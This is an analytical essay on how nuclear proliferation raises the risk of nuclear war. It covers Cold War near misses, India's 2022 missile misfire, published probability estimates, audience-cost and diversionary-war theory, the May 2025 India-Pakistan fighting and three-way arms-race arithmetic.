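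Political unrest can also lead officials to take risks they would normally avoid. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across its own territory. The marshal in charge knew the danger but wanted a visible success to protect the weapons programme from radicals.

Sagan warned that the good safety record of the newer nuclear states probably would not last. More than 20 years later, the disaster he feared has not happened. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have together had about 70 state-years since then, and even if each had run a 1 per cent risk of disaster every year, they would have had about a 50 per cent chance of avoiding one.

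### Near misses in 1962 and 1983

The most dangerous known incidents mostly occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, US destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, whose account Hellman repeats in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to arm the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, is usually credited with calming him. Baum and colleagues cite other accounts in which Arkhipov did calm the captain, but the submarine never came close to firing.

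On the same day, Captain Chuck Maultsby of the US Air Force got lost over the Arctic and flew his U-2 spy plane deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the US sent F-102s to protect him. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and the only safeguard against their use was the pilots' discipline. Maultsby found his way out before the two groups of fighters met.

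Also that day, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that did this, but Kennedy decided to wait.

The next day, officers at the North American Air Defense Command received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack. The officers discovered the error only after the expected explosion did not happen.

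On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union, after sunlight had confused its sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he had no technical evidence. According to *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013), Petrov distrusted the new system, thought it illogical for the United States to attack with only five missiles, and had "a funny feeling in my gut". Some weeks later, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO command exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a first strike. The exercise ended without an attack, and no single decision is known to have averted a war.

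Some of these safeguards would be harder to rely on elsewhere. The officers who feared for Tampa could wait to see whether there was an explosion, but a state that must launch its missiles or lose them cannot. Petrov had reason to doubt a warning of five missiles because the United States had thousands. If Pakistan's radars showed five missiles coming from India, the small number would be weaker evidence of a false alarm, because India has far fewer missiles than the United States.

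Historians disagree about how close any of these incidents came to war. A false alarm that someone catches is evidence of a fault, but also that the checks can work. Baum and colleagues list about 60 incidents that might have threatened nuclear war. If each had carried a 5 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 5 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been 55 per cent. Most were therefore probably less dangerous than the best-known stories suggest, though a few could have been much more dangerous than average.

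### The missile India fired into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and came down about 125 kilometres inside the country, where it damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. India did not acknowledge the launch for two days. Kimball notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that Pakistan did not fire back.

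India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August an air force inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Ul Hassan, 2024) quotes the more specific cause that the air force later gave the Delhi High Court. The missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box, and the convoy commander had failed to make sure the crew disconnected them before the convoy moved. This is the kind of accident Perrow described, in which a small lapse in routine work has a large effect before anyone can correct it.

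The accident was harmless partly by luck and partly because neither country expected an attack at the time. The missile was unarmed and hit nothing important. According to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, the Indian government told the court that the accident could have led to a warlike situation. In Pakistan, the analyst Atia Ali Kazmi rejects the official explanation and thinks India most likely fired the missile on purpose. Kazmi had months to study the evidence, so a commander with only a few minutes could reach the same conclusion.

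Faulty intelligence can also bring nuclear-armed states into confrontation, even when nothing is wrong with their weapons. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation, according to nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN investigation.

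### Estimates of the probability

Researchers have made few attempts to estimate the probability of nuclear war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used US false-alarm data and a mathematical model of the time between a warning and a launch. They concluded that if both superpowers adopted a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

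In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to full-scale war. His equation, as set out by Baum and colleagues, multiplies four quantities: the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis (0.06), the chance that one of these events becomes a crisis (0.33), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon (0.1 to 0.5), and the chance that this use leads to full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5). The result is between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent a year. Hellman based the first two numbers on history and had to guess the other two.

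In his later chapter, Hellman estimated the risk of major nuclear war from all causes at 1 per cent a year, to the nearest power of ten. He ruled out 10 per cent because the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At the past rate of one major crisis in 66 years, there would be about fifteen crises in that time, and he doubted that all of them would end peacefully.

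Lundgren used Bayesian statistics, which start from an initial belief and adjust it to the evidence. He assigned points to known and assumed mishaps during and after the Cold War, giving more to false missile warnings and to mishaps during crises. The points totalled 100, and he first assumed that each carried a 10 per cent chance of someone mistaking the mishap for an attack. Only one such mistake was known, so he lowered the chance to 1.4 per cent. He then combined this figure with his guesses about how likely a mistake was to cause a war, and with separate estimates for crises and conventional wars.

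| Study | What it estimates | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Attack triggered by a false alarm in a lengthy crisis, with launch on warning | about 50% | |
| Hellman, 2008 | War from a crisis like Cuba, per year | | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war, per year | about 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Lundgren | War from crises and mishaps during the Cold War | 44% | 7–91% |
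| Lundgren | The same, allowing for chance and adding conventional wars | 61% | 16–95% |

All these results rest heavily on judgement. No crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis has happened since the superpowers became able to launch on warning, so the situation that Wallace and colleagues modelled has never occurred. Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Assuming one such crisis every 66 years, that gives a risk of 0.5 to 0.8 per cent a year. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at one in 100, which gives 0.015 per cent a year.

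Lundgren's result depends on a single incident, Petrov's false alarm, which is the only mistake in his data even though Petrov reported it as false. Without it, the estimated risk from mishaps during the Cold War falls from 35 to 15 per cent, and the combined figure in the table falls from 44 to about 27 per cent. The ranges come from halving or doubling all the main assumptions at once. Baum and colleagues chose not to give an estimate because they thought it would need so much guesswork that it would probably be badly wrong. Their caution seems right, although a figure as low as one in a million is hard to defend when informed people disagree this much.

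Lundgren also considered the risk not worth taking. He estimated that over 66 years nuclear weapons prevented about 1.3 conventional world wars but produced 0.61 expected nuclear wars, and a nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a conventional world war. The estimate assumes that without nuclear weapons, world wars would have continued at the rate of 1855 to 1945, but the comparison is the right one to make. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, similarly argues that a theory that correctly predicts peace in most cases can still be a poor guide to policy if its few failures are nuclear wars.

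None of these studies estimates how much a tenth nuclear-armed state would add to the risk. They deal mainly with the United States and the Soviet Union, so they come closer to measuring the risk from one very dangerous rivalry. If that rivalry carries a risk of 1 per cent a year, another like it would raise the total to about 2 per cent. Most new rivalries would involve smaller arsenals and different warning systems, so the Cold War figures cannot simply be applied to them.

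### Conventional wars that escalate by accident

Accidents become more likely once two nuclear-armed states are fighting. Commanders may misread maps, sensors may fail, and an attack on communications may look like an attempt to disable nuclear forces. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models this danger. In the model, a challenger and a defender dispute something that neither values enough to start a nuclear war deliberately. If they fight, the war can end conventionally or in an accidental nuclear exchange, and a longer war leaves more time for an accident.

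Let *p* be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *λ* the yearly rate of accidental nuclear exchange, and *α* a number that sets how quickly wars end conventionally. Schram assumed that they end at a rate of *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a war between equals lasts longest. The chance that the war turns nuclear is then:

*λ* / (*λ* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

If *λ* is 0.02 and *α* is 0.25, an even war lasts about a year on average and has a 2 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war lasts about four months and the chance falls to 0.7 per cent. A new nuclear state with unreliable controls would have a higher *λ*. If *λ* were five times as high, an even war would have a 9 per cent chance of turning nuclear.

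This danger can keep the peace, but it can also invite aggression. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 to each side, and each would lose 100 in a nuclear war and 0.5 in a year of conventional fighting. Without nuclear risk, either side would fight if it had at least an even chance of winning. With *λ* at 0.02, each would need a 90 per cent chance. Two equal states would therefore avoid war, but the challenger could seize the territory, knowing the defender would not fight for it. The defender may then need larger conventional forces than in a world without nuclear weapons. If both sides value the territory much more highly, the added risk mainly discourages the challenger, and the defender can manage with smaller forces.

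The model also implies that nuclear-armed states that do fight may strike hard to end the war quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain India's military action in Kashmir in 2019, which theories that predict restraint don't explain well.

The model's weakest assumption is that short, one-sided wars are safer. A rapid advance could threaten the losing state's nuclear bases or survival, giving it a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. Schram excludes disputes over survival and leaves the effect of larger first strikes to future research. Many states build nuclear weapons because they fear for their survival, so the model may not fit the states most likely to acquire them next very well.

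### Small arsenals, calm periods and shared safety technology

Defenders of proliferation reply that a small arsenal is easier to control than a superpower's. Knopf cites Jordan Seng's article "Less is More", which argues that minor nuclear states have advantages in command and control. A state with ten warheads can put a few trusted people in charge, and it has no worldwide network of bombers, submarines and sensors to manage.

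If the risk of accidents were proportional to the number of warheads, a new nuclear-armed state with ten warheads would add only about 0.1 per cent to the world's risk. Its warheads would each have to be about 100 times as accident-prone as existing ones for it to add as much risk as the average nuclear-armed state does today. Sagan gives reasons to think new warheads are more dangerous, but perhaps not 100 times more. The reply is therefore strong for accidents inside an arsenal.

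The argument that small arsenals are safer is weaker for false alarms, which can start a war however few warheads a state has. The advantage of a small arsenal may also be temporary. Sagan recommended very small forces, with the weapons kept under civilian control, unassembled and away from missiles and aircraft. A state that fears a first strike has reasons to give up each of these precautions. India has already begun to deploy some warheads.

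In a second reply, *How nuclear proliferation causes conflict* (*Nonproliferation Review*, 2016), Michael Cohen argues that the most dangerous accidents happen when leaders with new nuclear weapons try to change the status quo and cause a crisis. He says that researchers who blame military organisations have overlooked these leaders' decisions, and that accidents outside nuclear crises are much less likely to escalate. The events of 1962 and Pakistan's calm response to the Indian missile in 2022 support his argument.

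Lundgren's figures support him only in part. Ordinary mishaps outside crises account for about 6 per cent of the war risk Lundgren assigned to mishaps, and those during crises for about a third. The remaining 60 per cent comes from false missile warnings and Able Archer, none of which happened during a crisis like the one over Cuba. These weights are guesses, but they show why the reply is less convincing for states ready to launch on warning. Cohen also accepts that leaders tend to be aggressive when their weapons are new and become more cautious with experience. A new nuclear state would therefore be most likely to cause crises in the years when its controls were least tested.

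Experienced nuclear powers could also help new ones make their weapons safer. If such help halved the risk in every arsenal, it would offset a doubling in the number of arsenals. Sagan favoured sharing secure storage, safer warhead designs and methods for screening staff, as long as the help did not make weapons quicker to use. But he thought the US government would worry that helping would look like approval of proliferation, and that the new state's military would not want to reveal its weaknesses. Safer weapons might also encourage a government to keep more of them on high alert, which would increase the danger from false alarms.

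States can examine their own nuclear systems without showing their arsenals to foreigners. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for such reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. The reviews require officers to report their own mistakes, which those at Malmstrom did not do.

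## Leaders who escalate under pressure at home

A leader can bring a country close to nuclear war even when every sensor and safeguard works. People often call such leaders irrational, but they use the word for three different problems.

A leader who wants to avoid nuclear war may misjudge the situation under stress, and any nuclear use that resulted would be inadvertent. Beardsley and colleagues report some evidence that the opening moves of a crisis are the most volatile, because neither government yet knows what the other will not tolerate.

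A leader may also understand the situation well and still make a choice that helps them but harms the country. For example, continuing a hopeless war can keep a ruler in power for another year while thousands of people die. Such a leader still fears nuclear retaliation, so deterrence can work, but they may accept more risk than the country would.

Deterrence would fail completely against a leader who did not care about survival. In his 2026 lecture *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard professor Matthew Bunn names al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo as groups that pursued nuclear weapons, but neither has governed a nuclear-armed state. Waltz expected even radical rulers to want a country they could keep ruling, and no ruler with nuclear weapons has clearly proved him wrong. A leader who wants to live and to stay in power is a more realistic worry.

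### Audience costs

When a leader makes a public threat and then backs down, voters or colleagues may punish the retreat. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) presents the best-known model of it. Two leaders in a crisis choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the punishment for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

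Suppose that a leader counts giving up a disputed territory as a loss of 1 and a war as a loss of 4. Each public step, such as a threat or a mobilisation, adds 1 to the loss from backing down. After two steps that loss is 3, still less than the loss from war. After four it is 5, and the leader prefers war. An opponent who recognises this, and has not gone as far, will concede. If both leaders come to prefer war to backing down before either learns how determined the other is, they will fight a war that neither wanted when the crisis began.

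The same mechanism can prevent wars. If empty threats damage leaders politically, a leader who makes a public threat probably means it, and the opponent can give way before fighting starts. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon therefore expected fewer escalatory steps in crises involving democracies, where voters can remove a leader. He also expected a higher chance of war when a democracy faced an authoritarian state.

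Fear of nuclear war limits how far audience costs can push a leader. If a leader counts backing down as a loss of 2 and nuclear war as a loss of 100, the leader should accept up to a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war to avoid backing down. A nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed enemy would carry a much higher risk, but another round of conventional air strikes might not. Audience costs are therefore more likely to cause further conventional escalation than a deliberate nuclear launch.

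Fearon's theory has more support from survey experiments than from historical cases. In the political scientist Michael Tomz's experiments, published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out from the start. Snyder and Borghard looked for the same reaction in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that left them no way out. Publics cared more about the policy than about whether the leader had kept a promise, and they wanted their country's honour defended whether or not the leader had made a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. According to the encyclopaedia article *Audience cost*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg also found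 no evidence of audience costs in a separate study of a dozen great-power crises.

Defenders of the theory reply that leaders who expect to be punished at home for empty threats will avoid making them, so historians should rarely find leaders who were punished. This is a fair objection to testing the theory by counting punished leaders. But if the prospect of punishment mattered, leaders should have worried about it in private. Snyder and Borghard found such worries only as a secondary influence in a few cases, where the public already wanted a hard line.

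The statistical evidence is weak too. Some early studies found that threats by democracies worked better, as the theory predicts. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that the data behind this finding contained few explicit threats, and they found no democratic advantage in data limited to explicit threats. A study summarised in PoliSciData's *Higher Costs, More Wars* estimated audience costs for each country and found that higher costs led countries to start more conflicts. But nobody can observe these costs directly, so the estimates depend on the study's model of how crises escalate.

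If Snyder and Borghard are right, publics that already want a hard line press leaders to escalate, and leaders' own threats add little to that pressure. Audience costs are then less likely to prevent wars, because a threat reveals a leader's intentions only if making it changes what the leader will do.

### Fighting to stay in power

A leader who is about to lose office anyway may gamble on a war that the country will probably lose. Suppose staying in office is worth 5 to the leader, conceding means certain removal, and fighting offers a 20 per cent chance of staying. Fighting is then worth 1 to the leader, however much it harms everyone else. If a nuclear war would be worth −100 to the leader, the gamble is worth taking as long as it raises the risk of one by less than 1 percentage point. If losing office would mean prison or execution, so that staying is worth 50, the leader would accept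 an increase of up to 10 percentage points.

The evidence suggests that how leaders might lose office matters. In a 2003 study of twentieth-century leaders, the political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that those at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, which contradicts the simplest version of the theory. In later work they found that leaders who feared removal by force, such as in a coup, were more likely to start conflicts. A prime minister facing defeat in an election may therefore be less likely to start a conflict than a dictator who could not retire safely.

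Bunn lists regime survival among the reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first. He reports that in 2022 US agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that President Vladimir Putin would use them if a Ukrainian counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Putin had less reason to fear nuclear retaliation than he would against a nuclear-armed opponent.

Leaders can also use a foreign quarrel to divert attention from trouble at home. A limited clash may be enough to rally the public, so they do not need to win a war. In 1982 Argentina's military rulers, who faced protests and an economic crisis, seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. Crowds celebrated at first, but the generals lost the war within weeks and soon fell from power. British nuclear weapons did not deter them, presumably because they did not expect Britain to use one over islands with fewer than 2,000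 inhabitants.

The Falklands case also shows why diversion is hard to prove. Argentina had claimed the islands for well over a century, so its rulers had a reason to seize them besides their own unpopularity. Chiozza and Goemans's earlier finding that insecure leaders did not start more crises is evidence against diversion as a general rule.

### Revenge and public support for nuclear use

Public anger after an attack can push a leader towards retaliation even if the leader has made no threat and does not fear losing office. *A Preference for War* (Trager 2024) found that publics often judge a settlement by whether it seems fair, and that leaders are sometimes most popular when the two sides split a disputed good equally. Belligerent language from a foreign leader makes the same compromise look imposed, which gives the leader at home more reason to fight. Two leaders who each talk tough to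 please their own voters can therefore make it politically harder for each other to accept peace.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino used survey experiments to test whether the American public would also accept nuclear use. Respondents chose between nuclear and conventional weapons. In one scenario, described in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), the target was an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. Support for a nuclear strike rose sharply when it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy the target. Most opponents seemed to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons, not a taboo.

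Sagan and Valentino used a harsher scenario in 2017. Iran attacks the United States, which can either continue a ground war and lose 20,000 soldiers or end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. A little over half of respondents preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and just under half preferred it if it would kill 2 million.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes a newer version with 2,957 American adults. Respondents read randomly assigned scenarios in which the ground war would kill from 100 to 40,000 soldiers and the bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Another group read about political tension at home instead of military deaths. People opposed to nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as the expected military deaths rose, but even 100 deaths produced significant support for using the larger bomb. When respondents saw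 both bombs together, some who had rejected nuclear use accepted the smaller one as a lesser evil.

The same experiment found more support for a strike that cut military deaths from 8,000 to zero than for one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. Support was also higher among people with punitive views on domestic matters such as the death penalty. A leader who thinks the same way could misjudge a nuclear decision even without public pressure.

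In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended this research to Britain, France and Israel, and found that many people there, as in the United States, would accept nuclear use if it offered a military advantage.

Voters who approve of a strike in a survey would not necessarily punish a leader who refused to order one, so these experiments don't show that the public would force a leader to use nuclear weapons. The enemies in the American scenarios also had no nuclear weapons. Press and colleagues' respondents were thinking about consequences, so they would probably be much less willing to attack a state that could destroy American cities. The experiments are better evidence about pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons, where public opinion may restrain leaders less than many people assume.

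Answers may also change when the stakes are real. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) objected that the early experiments used fictitious scenarios without real political stakes, and based their study on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign. A study summarised in World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* found that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made Americans less willing to support one. After a real attack, people would quickly get that information from pictures of the victims, but too late to prevent the first use.

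### Four days of fighting in May 2025

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan is the best recent test of how these pressures affect nuclear-armed governments. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly Hindu men, at a tourist site near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The table follows the chronology in *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, and *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials.

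| Date | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 April | Suspends a treaty on sharing river water and closes the main land crossing | Closes its airspace to Indian aircraft and halts trade |
| 7 May | Strikes nine sites that it links to militant groups | Apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft |
| 7–9 May | Attacks air-defence radars with drones | Sends waves of drones into India but publicly denies it |
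| 9–10 May | Strikes at least 11 military sites, including air bases | Fires ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases |
| 10 May | Accepts a ceasefire | Accepts a ceasefire |

Prime Minister Narendra Modi was under intense pressure to strike. Himal Southasian's *India's complete surrender to war lust after Pahalgam* describes calls for war from the media, the Hindu right and even the opposition. New Lines Magazine's *Are India and Pakistan Edging Closer to the Brink of War* quotes a television headline, "25 Minutes 24 Missiles Rain Hell on Pakistan". According to DW's *How the Kashmir conflict impacts Indian, Pakistani politics* (2025), opponents circulated old clips of Modi berating the previous prime minister for failing to respond to the 2008 attack on Mumbai. This resembles an audience cost, because Modi's own words had made restraint more politically damaging. But the public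 was already furious, so Snyder and Borghard would expect pressure to retaliate even without the clips.

Pakistan's leaders faced similar demands. DW quotes an analyst in Islamabad as saying that even liberal critics of the army wanted it to teach India a lesson. Before the strikes, the Dawn column *After the stand-off* predicted that India would have to do more than in 2019, when it bombed one site in Pakistan, and that Pakistan would then have to go further still.

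Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May. India had hit its targets, and Pakistan had shown it could shoot down Indian aircraft. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided this was not enough to deter another attack. They then made their position harder by denying the first drone raids. When India responded to those raids, the Pakistani public saw this as new aggression, and some of the elite complained privately that the government should already have hit back.

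The most dangerous step was probably India's strike on the Nur Khan air base in the early hours of 10 May. The base is near Islamabad, little more than a mile from the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that they had not meant to attack nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have read the strike as a sign that India was able to destroy its nuclear command. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, that the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". That may be partly an excuse, because Indian press accounts suggest that Pakistan had fired a ballistic missile about two hours earlier.

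That morning Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was scheduled. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio was meanwhile calling both governments. The United States had at first stayed out of the crisis, but Vice President JD Vance called Modi on 9 May after it received alarming intelligence. That afternoon the two countries' directors of military operations agreed over their hotline to a ceasefire in a conflict that had killed fewer than 200 people.

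Both governments held back throughout. India waited 15 days before striking, avoided military targets on the first night and did not prepare a ground invasion. Clary found no evidence that either side's piloted aircraft crossed into the other's airspace, and both sent fewer open nuclear signals than in many earlier crises. Modi accepted the ceasefire even though it angered some Hindu nationalists, which is hard to explain if public opinion left him no choice.

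Stopping was easier because both governments could claim victory. The Standard's *Majority of Pakistanis Believe Ceasefire Was Good Decision* reports a Gallup Pakistan poll of more than 750 people, in which 96 per cent thought Pakistan had won and 91 per cent supported the ceasefire. False reports had made it hard for people in either country to know what had happened. This probably helped their leaders to stop, because a clear defeat would have been much harder to present as a success.

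The same poll found that 93 per cent of Pakistanis thought better of the army than before. Many had previously resented its role in politics and the jailing of former prime minister Imran Khan. The Diplomat's *Military's Popularity Surge Reshapes Pakistan's Political Landscape After India Clashes* (2025) reports that the army chief, Asim Munir, became a field marshal after the fighting. The India Forum's *Pahalgam, Sindoor and After* (2025) argues that the army has an interest in provoking India because doing so rallies Pakistanis behind it. In Pakistan, Sarfraz's *India's strikes stem from fixation on vengeance* (2025) accuses Modi of attacking to distract Indians from the security failure at Pahalgam. Both accusations fit the theory of diversionary war, but gaining from a conflict does not prove that a leader started it for that reason.

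India's earlier choices are more informative. According to ORF America's *2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, India did not respond militarily to the Mumbai attack in 2008, sent ground troops against militants in 2016 and used air strikes in 2019. The public had reason to be angry each time, so anger alone does not explain the change. RSIS's *Operation Sindoor* dates the start of open retaliation to Modi's government. India's weapons had also improved, but the comparison suggests that who is in office matters a good deal.

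### How the number of leaders changes the risk

If each nuclear-armed state has a 5 per cent chance of having a highly risk-accepting leader at a given time, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* states has such a leader is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*

| Nuclear-armed states | Chance of at least one such leader | Average number of such leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 37% | 0.45 |
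| 10 | 40% | 0.50 |
| 15 | 54% | 0.75 |

The 5 per cent figure is only an illustration, and new nuclear states may differ from existing ones. If a tenth state had a 20 per cent chance of such a leader, the probability of at least one would be 50 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

Over a long period, the expected number of highly risk-accepting leaders matters more than the chance of having at least one. If leaders serve ten years each, nine states will have 45 leaders in 50 years, and the chance that at least one is highly risk-accepting is 90 per cent. With fifteen states, that chance rises only to 98 per cent, but the expected number of such leaders rises from about two to nearly four, so there are more occasions when one of them could face a crisis.

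The danger from a risk-accepting leader becomes acute only in a crisis. Suppose each nuclear-armed state has such a leader 5 per cent of the time, that these leaders face a serious crisis every ten years on average, and that each crisis has a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use. Each state then adds 0.01 per cent to the yearly risk, for a total of 0.09 per cent with nine states and 0.15 per cent with fifteen. The total grows in proportion to the number of states, as it does for accidents, though a new state with no serious rival would add less.

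Experience with nuclear weapons may make leaders more careful. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that new nuclear states were more likely than experienced ones to respond in kind when another state started a militarised dispute. This supports Cohen's view that leaders are most aggressive when their weapons are new. The finding is reassuring about old nuclear powers, but the next one may be more dangerous at first. If a new state were three times as dangerous as an experienced one for its first ten years and equally dangerous after that, it would add as much risk in 50 years as an experienced state would in 70.

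By 2025, India and Pakistan had 27 years of experience since their 1998 nuclear tests, and their clashes had become more severe since 2016. McClafferty found that each side believes it controlled the escalation in 2025, and one interviewee warned that this encourages both to take more risks. Another said that the next confrontation "will not start from zero". Surviving a crisis makes leaders more cautious only if they conclude that they were lucky rather than skilful.

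Advisers and institutions can also restrain a leader, and they probably prevent some nuclear use. To cancel the effect of going from nine states to fifteen, they would have to prevent 40 per cent of the nuclear use that would otherwise occur. Indian commanders said that a shared system for controlling escalation guided their attacks in 2025. But military organisations have their own interests. Clary notes that the Indian air force, which had apparently just lost several aircraft, also wanted to destroy Pakistan's air defences. In Pakistan the army dominates nuclear policy and gained the most politically from the fighting, so it may not be a reliable check on escalation. In the United States the president can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent.

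Public commitments could still prevent a war if they make a threat believable. After the fighting, India declared that it would treat another terrorist attack from Pakistan as an act of war, according to IISS's *India's hardening policies towards terrorism and Pakistan* (2025). This may discourage Pakistan's government from supporting such an attack, but it cannot deter a militant group that wants the two countries to fight. It would also make it harder for an Indian prime minister to do nothing, as India's government did in 2008. The public mood had not softened much a year later, when 54 per cent of Indians named Pakistan as their country's greatest threat and 43 per cent of Pakistanis named India, according to Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026).

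## Crises and agreements among three or more nuclear powers

Counting pairs of nuclear-armed states leaves out how a third can affect relations between two others. The third state can help end a conflict, as in May 2025, when US officials pressed India and Pakistan to stop fighting. But it can also join a war, profit from it or provoke it, and its growing arsenal can make the other two unwilling to limit theirs.

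The number of possible groups of three reflects part of the added complexity of crises among more than two nuclear powers. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 such groups, so nine states make 84 and ten make 120. A tenth state forms a new group with each of the 36 existing pairs, which raises the number of groups by 43 per cent, while the number of pairs rises by 25 per cent.

Most of these groups are harmless, as most pairs are. If the nine states have about eight serious rivalries, as Acton's map suggests, only 11 of the 84 groups of three contain more than one rivalry. The United States, Russia and China form the only group in which all three states are rivals of each other. By the same count, a South Korean bomb aimed at North Korea would add one group with more than one rivalry. An Iranian bomb would add four, because one of Iran's two main enemies, the United States,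 already has three nuclear-armed rivals.

### Three states cannot all match the other two

Two rivals can each have as many warheads as the other. Three rivals cannot each have as many as the other two combined. If their arsenals are *a*, *b* and *c*, all three of these conditions would have to hold:

*a* ≥ *b* + *c*

*b* ≥ *a* + *c*

*c* ≥ *a* + *b*

Adding the three conditions gives *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2(*a* + *b* + *c*), so the total would have to be at least twice itself, which is impossible for any total above zero. Even two of the conditions cannot both hold if all three states have warheads. The first two, for example, add up to *a* + *b* ≥ *a* + *b* + 2*c*, which is true only if the third state has none.

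SIPRI's stockpile figures for January 2026 show how this applies to the three largest nuclear powers.

| State | Its own warheads | The other two combined | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 4,320 | +80 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,020 | −1,320 |
| China | 620 | 8,100 | −7,480 |

Russia can just match the combined arsenals of the United States and China, but not for long. China's arsenal has grown by about 100 warheads a year since 2023, according to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026). If the United States built up to 5,020 warheads to match Russia and China together, Russia would need 5,640 to match the United States and China, and the United States would then need 6,260. The race would have no stopping point because the United States and Russia would each need to exceed the other's arsenal by the size of China's.

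Cioffi-Revilla (2024) argues in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* that three or more adversaries cannot stably deter one another, whatever their levels of armament, unless they form two alliances, which would make the problem two-sided again.

The arithmetic is correct, but deterrence does not require parity. A state needs enough warheads to do unacceptable damage to each rival after the worst attack they could make together. If 50 warheads would be enough against each of two rivals, it needs 100 surviving warheads, however many the rivals have. All three states can meet that condition at once. President Trump put the point more bluntly when he told Fox News on the morning of a summit in November 2026 that "you only need about ten", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

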